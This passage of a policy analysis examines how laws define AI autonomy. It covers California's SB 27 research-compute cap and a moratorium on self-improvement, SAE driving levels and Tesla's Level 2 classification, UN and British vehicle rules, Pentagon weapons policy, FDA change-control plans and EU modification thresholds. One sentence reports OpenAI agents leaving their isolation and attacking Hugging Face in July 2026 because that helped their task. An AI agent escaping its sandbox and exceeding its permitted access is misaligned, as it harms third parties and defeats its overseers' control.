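| Operations performed | 73 per cent | No |

The company could defend each figure and would choose 25 per cent. A developer with several kinds of chip has even more room to lower its figure, because it can use the highest-rated ones for customers' requests. This also makes the cap unfair to a competitor with only one kind of chip.

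The Legislature could fix most of this by having Cal OES publish a table that assigns one value to each kind of chip, and by counting the hours that a company assigns chips to research. The company would then gain nothing by changing the number format, but it could still argue about which hours were research. An engineer who asks an agent to repair the billing system is not doing AI research, but one who asks it to speed up the software that runs models may be helping both customers and researchers.

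A more basic weakness is that the cap limits the share of a company's computing that goes to research, not the amount. If a company with 100,000 chips has to cut its research share from 60 to 30 per cent, its research chips fall from 60,000 to 30,000. Once it has doubled its total to 200,000, it can use 60,000 again. The cap therefore delays a growing company by about as long as it takes to double its computing. It also favours companies with many customers over ones that mostly do research, and would reward a company for giving away computing-heavy services to enlarge its total. The pseudonymous AI engineer Roon, who likes AB 1, has mixed feelings about SB 27 because he is worried about its fractional cap, according to Mowshowitz.

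### Small models and outside researchers

Both limits exempt research with models trained on 10^25 operations or fewer. Lifland and colleagues consider this exemption one of the bill's two main problems. They think training methods are probably improving so fast that a new model just below the threshold can outperform larger models old enough to have cleared a waiting period of several months.

Whether they are right depends on the length of the wait. At Epoch AI's rate of one halving every eight months, a model trained with 10^25 operations would take more than two years to match one that needed 10^26. If methods now improve three times as fast, it would take about nine months. At that faster rate, the older large model would still be better than a new small one after a three-month wait, but a one-year wait would achieve little because the small model would be better by then.

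Distillation might get a company there sooner, because the company could immediately give its researchers a small model distilled from its newest large one. SB 27's ban on using a new model's output covers material improvements to frontier designs and training methods, but a company could argue that a model below 10^25 operations is not at the frontier.

The analysis recommends removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would have a limited effect, because the spending test would still confine the bill to a few companies. But those companies use many minor models, such as ones that complete a line of code as an engineer types, and they would have to wait after every update before using each one. Exempting models that perform poorly on a fixed set of research tasks would fit the purpose better, though it would reintroduce a capability test.

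The same line weakens the spending test, which counts only money spent on research with models above 10^25 operations. Researchers usually try new training methods on small models first. A company that spent $3 billion a year, and attributed $2.1 billion to small models and $900 million to large ones, would fall outside the cap even if most of what it learned from the small models helped it train the next large one. Counting all spending on general-purpose AI research would prevent this.

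Another gap is that a start-up could rent a new model from its developer and immediately use it for AI research, without the computing counting toward the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues mainly fear that the developer could then obtain the results by buying the start-up, licensing its methods or hiring its staff. The rule against using what a new model generates might cover such a purchase, but an inspector would have to trace a training method to the model that first suggested it. A simpler fix would be to count any outside company's research toward a developer's cap if the developer has paid for the work or has rights to the results.

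Another gap is that changes to an agent's notes, tools and instructions would not restart the waiting period. A company could spend that time building a better harness, as long as it did not use the new model to automate the work. But a system that adjusted its own weights every day would never complete the wait, which would effectively bar it from frontier research. Becker may want this result, since such a system is close to what people fear.

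### Enforcement and timing

The cap would begin in April 2027, but the bill requires independent checks of developers' monthly reports only from October 2028. Cal OES would have no power to audit the reports during those 18 months, so the state would largely have to trust developers' figures. By October 2028, the methods that companies chose in 2027 may have become accepted practice.

Only the Attorney General could enforce the limits, and the bill contains no criminal penalties. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves this percentage blank too. At $1 million a day, a full year over the cap would cost $365 million, which a company that spends many billions on computing might be willing to pay. If the bill set even 0.1 per cent per day, a company with $50 billion in revenue would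 face fines of $50 million a day, which would deter it much more.

The April date is ambitious, because an ordinary California statute passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. For the bill to take effect sooner, the Legislature would have to pass it as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. The other main worry in *Analyzing SB 27* is that the bill will do too little and come too late. One member of the group sees a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by May 2027, and the others' estimates fall later that year.

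SB 27's limits could at least be kept current, as Focal News reports that Cal OES would adjust the caps every quarter. Under SB 53, a state agency can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature, once a year. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives this as a reason not to copy SB 53 into federal law. Quarterly changes might frustrate companies that plan data centres years ahead, but a percentage set in early 2027 could be badly wrong by the end of the year.

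### Arguments over the bills

Supporters mostly accept that SB 27 has flaws but argue that waiting for a better bill is riskier. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed it a year earlier because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, supports both bills, arguing that good legislation should not be rejected for being imperfect. Lifland and colleagues hope, "quite optimistically", that SB 27 could gain about a year for governments to negotiate wider limits and for researchers to work on safety.

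A delay also postpones medical and scientific benefits, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely someone thinks a loss of control is. In response to the worry about competitors, Becker says the United States will not win an AI race by building a system it cannot understand or control. That is a good argument if such a system is close, but it is less reassuring to someone who expects a Chinese developer to catch up during the delay and release the same system anyway.

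State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has also called for an industry-wide pact, which would not leave some companies free to continue. In his *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, he and lawmakers from New York and Illinois ask the leading companies to agree to pace development, with independent verification. A pact could bind companies' work everywhere, but it would have to define "pace", as a statute would, and a company could leave it.

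Critics of SB 27's exemption can raise the same objection Governor Newsom made when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His administration has since changed its position on other parts of SB 1047, including baseline safety standards and a way to shut models down, and recommended them in a November 2026 report.

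The exemption for safety work will also cause disputes. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements, which they presented as a step toward safer systems. Five years later, OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT useful to millions of people. If a company uses a new model for similar work during the waiting period, an inspector could reasonably classify that work as either safety research or product development. The same question would arise if Cal OES required companies to use a minimum share of their computing for risk mitigation. Lifland and colleagues think the rules on the waiting period may need to be more specific before anyone can enforce them.

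Opponents could also argue that one state should not set the pace of research for the whole country, even if Congress rejects proposals to override state AI laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. SB 27 would limit what a company does in its own data centres, wherever they are, rather than what it sells to Californians, so a court might want a closer connection to the state than the pork case required. The companies' headquarters and research staff in California would help to establish that connection.

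### A moratorium on self-improvement

SB 11 would go further than either of the larger bills, and Mowshowitz describes it as an outright moratorium. It appears to be the bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that, according to Focal News, would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement technology. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) calls the target "self-improving artificial intelligence", which is different because a system can rewrite its own tools without helping to build a successor.

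Unlike a cap, a moratorium has to identify the forbidden activity exactly. SB 27 caps research computing, so a week of experiments run by an agent counts toward the cap whether the agent is closely supervised or unsupervised. A moratorium on all such experiments would stop ordinary research at every leading company, while a moratorium on only the unsupervised ones would have to define how much supervision is enough.

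Another McNerney measure, probably SB 13, would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators. Combined with a moratorium, it could help with this problem, because evaluators who follow the work daily can judge, before the company trains the next model, whether people are directing the work. The test would still depend on their judgement, so the state would need a way to settle disagreements between evaluators at different companies.

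### Regulating companies by what they spend

AB 1 and SB 27 both reserve their strictest rules for companies that spend a lot on research. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). They think the law should regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI instead of individual models, and they offer yearly research spending as a possible test of which companies to regulate.

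Many of the dangers depend on how a company behaves across all its projects: how well it protects its weights and research secrets, what it does with unreleased models, and how much of its research it delegates to AI. A law that regulates companies can also apply when no single model is responsible, as with the doubling of progress that Anthropic announced.

A threshold based on research spending can cover companies that SB 53's revenue threshold misses. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without a product to sell. A company in that position could build very advanced AI and still have too little revenue to be "large" under SB 53, but it could hardly do so without spending money on staff and computing.

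A developer might try to stay below a spending limit by describing research as maintenance or by moving it to an affiliate. The federal tax credit for research creates the opposite incentive, since companies gain by reporting more of it. California could require a developer to explain any difference between the research it reports to the tax authorities and the research it reports under AB 1. The two figures would not match exactly, because much of a large company's research is unrelated to frontier AI, but inspectors could use a sudden gap to decide where to look.

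Spending does not track danger closely either. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3, its efficient 2024 model, cost about $5.6 million in rented computing, excluding earlier research and staff. This mismatch matters more for AB 1, which is meant to prevent accidents, than for SB 27, which is meant to slow the leading companies. An agent that breaks into other people's computers does the same damage whether its developer spent $90 million or $110 million on research, but only the second developer would have a state evaluator on site.

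## Driverless cars and autonomous weapons: how existing law defines autonomy

A 2012 California law requires companies to get a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, so the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to define autonomy in a way that excluded ordinary cars with cruise control. It adopted a scale from SAE International, an engineering association. Defence officials have written their own definitions for weapons that choose their targets. Lawmakers can study how companies and armed forces have reacted to these definitions over the years, but they do not yet have similar evidence for AI agents.

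### The SAE levels

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) divides driving automation into six levels. The level depends on who performs the driving task, who takes over if the system cannot continue, and whether the system works only in certain conditions. The driving task includes steering, braking and responding to traffic, but not choosing the destination.

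| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could go |

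A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, which can include the type of road, the weather, the speed and the area. For regulators, the most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the system. A Level 3 user can look away but must take over soon after the system alerts them. At Level 4 the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so the user can sleep.

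SAE International explains that its levels of driving automation are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer assigns a level according to how it intends the driver and the system to share the work, and no set of tests could conclusively verify it. If the user of a Level 3 system falls asleep, the system stays at Level 3 and the user still officially counts as ready to take over. A higher level also does not imply greater ability. Shuttles on closed courses, such as those at airports, have been at Level 4 for decades, although a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather needs much better technology. An SAE level therefore describes how much a system is permitted to do by itself, as does the scale for AI agents that Feng and colleagues based on the user's role.

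### How Tesla stayed at Level 2

California's permits and reporting duties apply from Level 3. Tesla classes its Full Self-Driving system as Level 2. The system can steer, brake and navigate city streets while the owner watches. If California had deemed the cars autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, including those under manual control, and the state would have published the reports, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). Companies with permits also had to report how often their test cars left autonomous mode.

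Tesla told the DMV in December 2020 that even the final release of its city-streets feature would stay at Level 2. It did not expect changes that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task, according to a letter that The Deep Dive quotes. Meanwhile, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was predicting Level 5 by the end of 2021. The DMV asked Tesla about this prediction on a call in March 2021. According to the DMV's notes, which it released after a public records request (California DMV, 2021), Tesla representative CJ Moore said that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality" and that a higher level would require one or two million miles between driver interventions.

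Tesla's pilot cars had driven only about 153,000 miles by then, so they could not have shown that rate even if no driver had touched the wheel. But Moore's figure measures ability, and an SAE level depends on intent. The DMV had two conflicting statements from Tesla about its intent, and for the time being it relied on the one in the letter.

Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in Robohub's *California's AV testing rules apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2022) that the DMV had chosen wrongly. He distinguishes a system's functional level, what the developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, what the developer hopes it will eventually do. Every self-driving car in testing needs a human driver for safety, so a rule based only on the functional level would exempt the tests California meant to regulate. J3016 supports his argument because it rejects classifying a Level 4 design as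 Level 2 just because a test driver supervises it. Uber claimed a similar exemption for its San Francisco test cars in 2016, and the DMV revoked their registrations. Tesla's case was less clear because its drivers were mostly customers making their own trips.

This is serious under-inclusion. California collected detailed reports on small fleets with trained test drivers but not on a system that ordinary customers were using in city traffic. By August 2026 some owners were using it for 95 per cent of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), and it was still at Level 2. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, also treats it as partial automation. The public did have some information, because NHTSA has required reports of certain crashes involving Level 2 systems since 2021. An attentive driver is also a real safeguard,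 but it is uncertain whether a driver stays attentive while the system does 95 per cent of the driving.

California has since acted on both the name and the definition. In December 2025 the DMV ruled that Tesla had used the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). New regulations followed in April 2026. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above. It lets the DMV rely on any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media, so a chief executive's public promises could now count as evidence. Tesla could still argue that its cars fall outside the definition, because another sentence of it requires the vehicle to be capable of operating without a person's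 control or monitoring.

California's DMV also stopped collecting reports of every disengagement, or exit from autonomous mode. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included routine and precautionary interventions and gave little insight into safety. Suppose two companies with equally good systems each drive 100,000 miles. One tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 200 times. The other tells them to wait for an obvious mistake, and they take over 20 times. The second company looks ten times better because its drivers take more risks. The new rule counts takeovers only when a system failure causes them, but the manufacturer will usually be the first to judge what counts as a failure.

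### Approving one function by numbers

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which hold a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead. It does not measure how autonomous the car is. The original version allowed these systems only up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

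If the system needs the driver to take over, it must normally give them at least 10 seconds before it begins an emergency stop. Raising the speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h more than doubled the distance the system must drive unaided in that time, from 167 to 361 metres. The system must also check that a driver is available, using signs such as blinking, head movements or touching the controls.

The regulation even specifies which collisions the system must avoid when a slower car cuts in. If the other car keeps a steady speed and was visibly moving across for at least 0.72 seconds, the system has to avoid a collision whenever

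*T* > *v* / 12 + 0.35.

Here *T* is the time in seconds before the cars would collide, measured as the other car enters the lane, and *v* is the difference in their speeds in metres per second. If the other car is travelling 10 metres per second (36 km/h) slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The system must avoid a collision if the gap is 15 metres, but this rule does not require it to at 8 metres.

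A manufacturer must apply to a national authority for approval and cannot approve its own system. The authority's engineers or appointed testers check the system on a track and on the road, and other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval. Two authorities should usually reach the same result on the numerical tests, but this consistency requires a very narrow scope. The tests do not cover a car turning left across traffic in a town, for example. The regulation therefore also needs a broader standard for situations it does not list, under which the system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

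### The British self-driving test

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers any kind of driving, sets a two-part "self-driving test". The manufacturer must have designed or adapted the vehicle intending a feature to let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately if needed. "Safely" means to an "acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of a traffic offence.

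The Secretary of State, the responsible minister, decides whether a vehicle passes, taking into account a published statement of safety principles. The *Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe the aim as safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The phrase "acceptably safe" is vague, but the minister applies it before the vehicle goes into use.

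Evidence that driverless cars are as safe as careful and competent drivers is harder to get than the legal wording suggests. If deaths occur at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls below 5 per cent when *n* exceeds about 3/*r*. About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads, where vehicles travel roughly 330 billion miles. A company would therefore need more than 600 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars were no more deadly than average. Official statistics do not show how much lower the rate is for careful and competent drivers. California requires 50,000 miles of testing for a light vehicle at each phase before a company can move on, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That gives the company experience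 but almost no evidence about deaths. Minor crashes are much more common, so they provide useful evidence sooner.

Tesla's system, as Tesla describes it, would fail the British test. The law firm Slaughter and May concludes in *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* that "hands off, eyes on" features should not qualify. But a British manufacturer has little reason to want its car to fail, because according to the government's *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), a vehicle must pass before legal responsibility for its behaviour can move away from the person inside. A company in California takes on duties by admitting that its car is autonomous, while a company in Britain must prove that its car passes if it wants to sell one whose owner can stop watching the road.

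The scheme is not yet running. The official text labels the part of the Act containing the test "prospective", and in 2025 the government set a target of implementing the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

### The UN's global rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first worldwide rules for fully autonomous driving, including a common method of validation, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules comprise a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's approvals and a Global Technical Regulation under a separate agreement. Countries in the second agreement, which include the United States and China, would have to write the regulation into their own law. Both texts extend beyond Regulation 157 to vehicles with nobody ready to take over, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a supplier's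 guide.

The forum set requirements for the manufacturer instead of trying to write a formula for every manoeuvre. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor its vehicles after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). It must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as the core of the regulation.

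Regulators could set numerical limits for keeping to a motorway lane, but when they extended the rules to driving in general, they had to judge each manufacturer's argument that its system is safe. Two authorities are much more likely to disagree about such an argument than about whether a system meets a 10-second limit. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

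The UN Regulation is also still a draft and cannot take effect before early 2027. The UN Secretary-General received it, provisionally numbered 185, on 28 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the formal notice (United Nations, 2026). Manufacturers will also keep updating the software after a vehicle is approved, a problem that medical regulators have already had to face.

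### Weapons that select and engage targets

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without congressional approval.

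This definition is based on what the weapon can do, and it treats supervision differently from the SAE levels. A car stays at Level 2 if its driver must watch the road, but a weapon that can choose a target and fire without further input is autonomous even if an operator watches it and can override it. The two differ because a driver who sees a mistake can often brake in time, while a ship's crew may have only seconds to judge whether an incoming object is a missile.

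Pentagon policy generally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), by a former Pentagon official, complains that officials and foreign leaders often cite such a requirement, although it has never existed. The policy does require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and what is appropriate varies with the weapon.

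The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as selecting a target. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a "specific target group", and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that nobody outside the department knows how broadly it interprets that phrase. If an operator picks out five tanks on a screen and a drone decides which to hit first, the drone is plainly semi-autonomous. If the operator tells it to attack any tank within 20 kilometres, the drone seems to be selecting the targets, yet a contractor could describe all the tanks in the area as one group. The same difficulty arises with AI agents, since a person can instruct an agent to "fix this error" or to "keep our software secure", and the second instruction leaves far more for the agent to decide.

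Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions of the directive and found that the department had removed "human" before "operator". The change makes little difference in practice, because the directive defines an operator as a person. A law on AI agents would need a similar definition, since one agent can now approve another's work.

### Older defences and the UN weapons talks

Taken literally, the American definition covers weapons that have been in service for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980, can detect, track and shoot down missiles without further input once its crew puts it in automatic mode. The department still counts such weapons as autonomous but exempts many of them from the senior review. The exemption covers supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. According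 to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision extended it to systems that protect uncrewed vehicles, as long as they target equipment and not people.

Governments have had the same argument for more than a decade in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Their group of experts had a mandate to finish its work in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The draft it has been negotiating describes a lethal autonomous weapon, in substance, as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. This definition is close to the American one and would also cover Phalanx. Countries that rely on such defences do not want them banned, and can point to their long use against missiles and aircraft under a crew's supervision.

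One response is to narrow the definition. In 2018 China proposed five features for the weapons it wanted to prohibit: lethality, no human involvement throughout the process, no way to stop the weapon once started, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn and expand its functions beyond what people expect. This description clearly excludes Phalanx, but it also excludes almost any weapon an army would want. If a weapon had to have all five features, a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding a way to stop it. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition of superintelligence has a similar weakness, because it requires three characteristics together.

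Drafters can instead keep the definition broad and vary the consequences. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would allow others within limits on the type of target, the duration, the area and the scale of use. Phalanx could then stay in service, while an identical gun mounted on a truck and sent into a city would break the limits. This approach gives inspectors more work, because they have to check how an army uses a weapon as well as what it can do. It is still the better model for a broad technology, because drafters do not have to distort the definition to protect a few familiar cases.

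### From cars and weapons to general-purpose AI

| Definition | What puts a system in the class | Who decides | Effect of a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Level 3 or above | The manufacturer intends the system to do the whole driving task | The manufacturer | Takes it out, unless the supervision is only for testing |
| UN Regulation 157 | The lane-keeping system meets fixed requirements | A national authority | The driver can look away but must stay available |
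| British self-driving test | The maker intends, and the vehicle is able, to travel safely and legally unmonitored | The Secretary of State | A vehicle that needs monitoring fails |
| Directive 3000.09 | The weapon can select and engage targets after activation | Defense Department officials | None, though it can bring an exemption |

A coding agent whose user watches every step would not be autonomous under the car definitions, but it would be under the logic of the weapons directive. Lawmakers can choose between these approaches by asking whether the supervisor could step in before the harm is done. There is plenty of time to do so when reviewing an agent's draft of a contract, but probably not when watching an agent send commands to a thousand computers. A law about the latter kind of work should not exempt an agent just because a person has a stop button.

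The directive's focus on a specific act would also work well in a statute on AI agents. The statute could cover any agent that can pay money, or run code on someone else's computer, without further approval from a person. An inspector could test for either ability in an afternoon, without measuring autonomy in general. The approach works much less well for long-term planning and AI research, which consist of many ordinary acts, such as reading a file or starting an experiment, that are harmless individually.

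The British incentive is harder to copy. Road law already makes a human driver responsible, so a manufacturer benefits from proving that its car doesn't need one. No general law requires a person to supervise an AI agent, so most developers would gain nothing from passing a similar test. Legislators would first have to require supervision by default. For example, they could require a named person to supervise any agent that prescribes medicine until its developer shows that it can work safely alone.

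The largest difference between driverless cars and general-purpose models is that driving is one task. J3016 lists its parts, a manufacturer can state the roads and weather it designed a system for, and a regulator can compare the results with those of human drivers over billions of miles. A general-purpose model has no such list of tasks or conditions. It also has no equivalent of the careful and competent driver, a familiar legal standard, because no human profession does everything the model can do.

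A developer can set boundaries for a particular use. Suppose a company has an agent that pays invoices of up to £500 from existing suppliers. A tester could run it on 10,000 old invoices and compare its errors with those of the clerks who handled them. A regulator could then approve that use, much as it approves a lane-keeping system for motorways. The approval would apply only to that use, because the test would reveal little about how the same model would behave with open web access and an instruction to raise profits.

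An AI agent would also have to stay within such limits. SAE International expects a Level 3 or 4 system to monitor its own operating conditions and not run outside them, and getting around that limit would not help a motorway-only car do its task. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to stay isolated, but they left because doing so helped with their task. A regulator that approved an AI agent for limited conditions would have to check whether the agent could get out of them, which again means testing the model's ability.

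## Medical software that changes after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device based on tests of one version. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes how a device whose software keeps learning may come to differ from the version the FDA reviewed. Under the ordinary rules, a manufacturer must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its software every month could need twelve new authorisations a year, so it might prefer to leave a weaker version in use.

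The American solution is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to sell the device, and the FDA authorises them along with the device. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and accepted plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the plans a firm legal basis in December 2022 with section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

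Under Section 515C (§ 360e–4 in the U.S. Code), a manufacturer does not need a new application for a change that is "consistent with" an authorised plan. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get an unfinished product approved by promising to improve it. The section does not define learning or self-modification. An inspector only has to compare what the manufacturer did with what the plan allows.

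### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain for AI software. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and manufacturers still have to apply again for some changes (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The guidance does not bind manufacturers, who can propose another approach that satisfies the statute.

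The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends that it include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For each one, the manufacturer states how often it expects to make the change, whether every device will get it or only those at certain hospitals, and whether a person or the software itself will put it into effect.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make each change, from collecting new data and retraining the software to testing it against pass marks and releasing the update to users. The manufacturer must keep the test data separate from the training data, because otherwise the software could score well by memorizing the answers. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and abandon the change.

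The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together. Changes that are safe separately can be harmful together. For example, one update might reduce a device's false alarms by making the alarm less sensitive, while another extends its use to patients whose early symptoms are weaker.

In Kaplow's terms, a plan is a rule because the FDA and the manufacturer settle its content before anyone acts. But each plan covers a single product, so the FDA did not have to find one definition of a significant change that suits both a ventilator and a skin camera.

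### An X-ray program retrained for new machines

One of the guidance's hypothetical devices reads chest X-rays and flags those in which a feeding tube may be in the wrong place, so that a radiologist looks at them sooner. It works with certain X-ray machines. The manufacturer's plan is to retrain it to catch more misplaced tubes and to make it work with additional machines. With invented figures for the pass mark, and one case borrowed from the guidance's ventilator example, the plan would sort changes like this:

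| What the manufacturer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrains on new images, raising the share of misplaced tubes it catches from 85 to 90 per cent | Inside the plan |
| Adds two makes of X-ray machine, with equivalent accuracy on both | Inside the plan |
| Adds a third make, but accuracy on it is worse | The manufacturer may not release this change |
| Retrains as planned, but decides which tubes are really misplaced by a method that is not in the protocol | Probably needs a new application |
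| Trains the program to spot a collapsed lung as well | Needs a new application |

The program in the last row finds collapsed lungs as accurately as it finds misplaced tubes, and the manufacturer trained it on the same database of images. It still needs a new application because the plan did not include finding collapsed lungs, and good test results do not exempt a change that the plan left out.

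A pass mark needs careful wording even in a case this simple. Suppose the retrained program catches 368 of 400 misplaced tubes, or 92 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 89 to 95 per cent. The program passes if the estimate has to reach 90 per cent, but fails if the lower end of the interval has to. If it caught 920 of 1,000, the same rate, the lower end would be just above 90 per cent and the program would pass either way. The FDA can require the manufacturer to settle the wording before either of them has seen a result.

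The manufacturer decides whether a change fits the plan, tests it and keeps the records. The FDA generally learns the details from the manufacturer's next application, and even then it does not intend to re-review changes that followed the plan. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. A manufacturer that is unsure about a change can ask the FDA first.

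### How many devices have plans

Plans are still fairly uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or about 17 per cent. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, most of them before Congress acted.

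At least one company has used its plan for a substantial update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The manufacturer also had to check that the update was no worse for particular groups of patients.

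The FDA does not appear to publish a count of devices that keep learning in use, and there may be no such devices. In 2019 it wrote that the AI software it had authorised typically had "locked" algorithms, which give the same result each time for the same input. The guidance allows for plans that let software change itself automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for such changes. But in all of its hypothetical examples, the manufacturer makes the change. Experience so far is therefore with companies modifying software, which offers little evidence about software that modifies itself.

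Other countries may follow the same approach. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that in August 2026 a forum of medical regulators finalised principles for adopting change control plans.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and programs that rank job applicants. A provider must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

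Article 43(4) makes an express exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes. These rules do not yet apply to medical devices, so nobody knows how much detail authorities will expect.

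The European exception may be easier to abuse. In the United States, the FDA reviews every plan. In the EU, an independent body checks most medical devices that carry more than a low risk, but the provider of a program that ranks job applicants usually assesses its own system. That provider could describe the expected changes broadly enough to cover almost anything, and it would not need outside approval first.

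### A third of the original computing power

General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so the European Commission uses a different test for them. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model, for example by training it further on legal documents, becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The company then has a provider's duties. The Commission treats a modification as likely to have such an effect if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

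For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the modifier cannot find or estimate the original figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 for a model in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10^23 for any other. A modifier who could not find or estimate the figure for this model would therefore face a lower threshold of 3.3 × 10^24.

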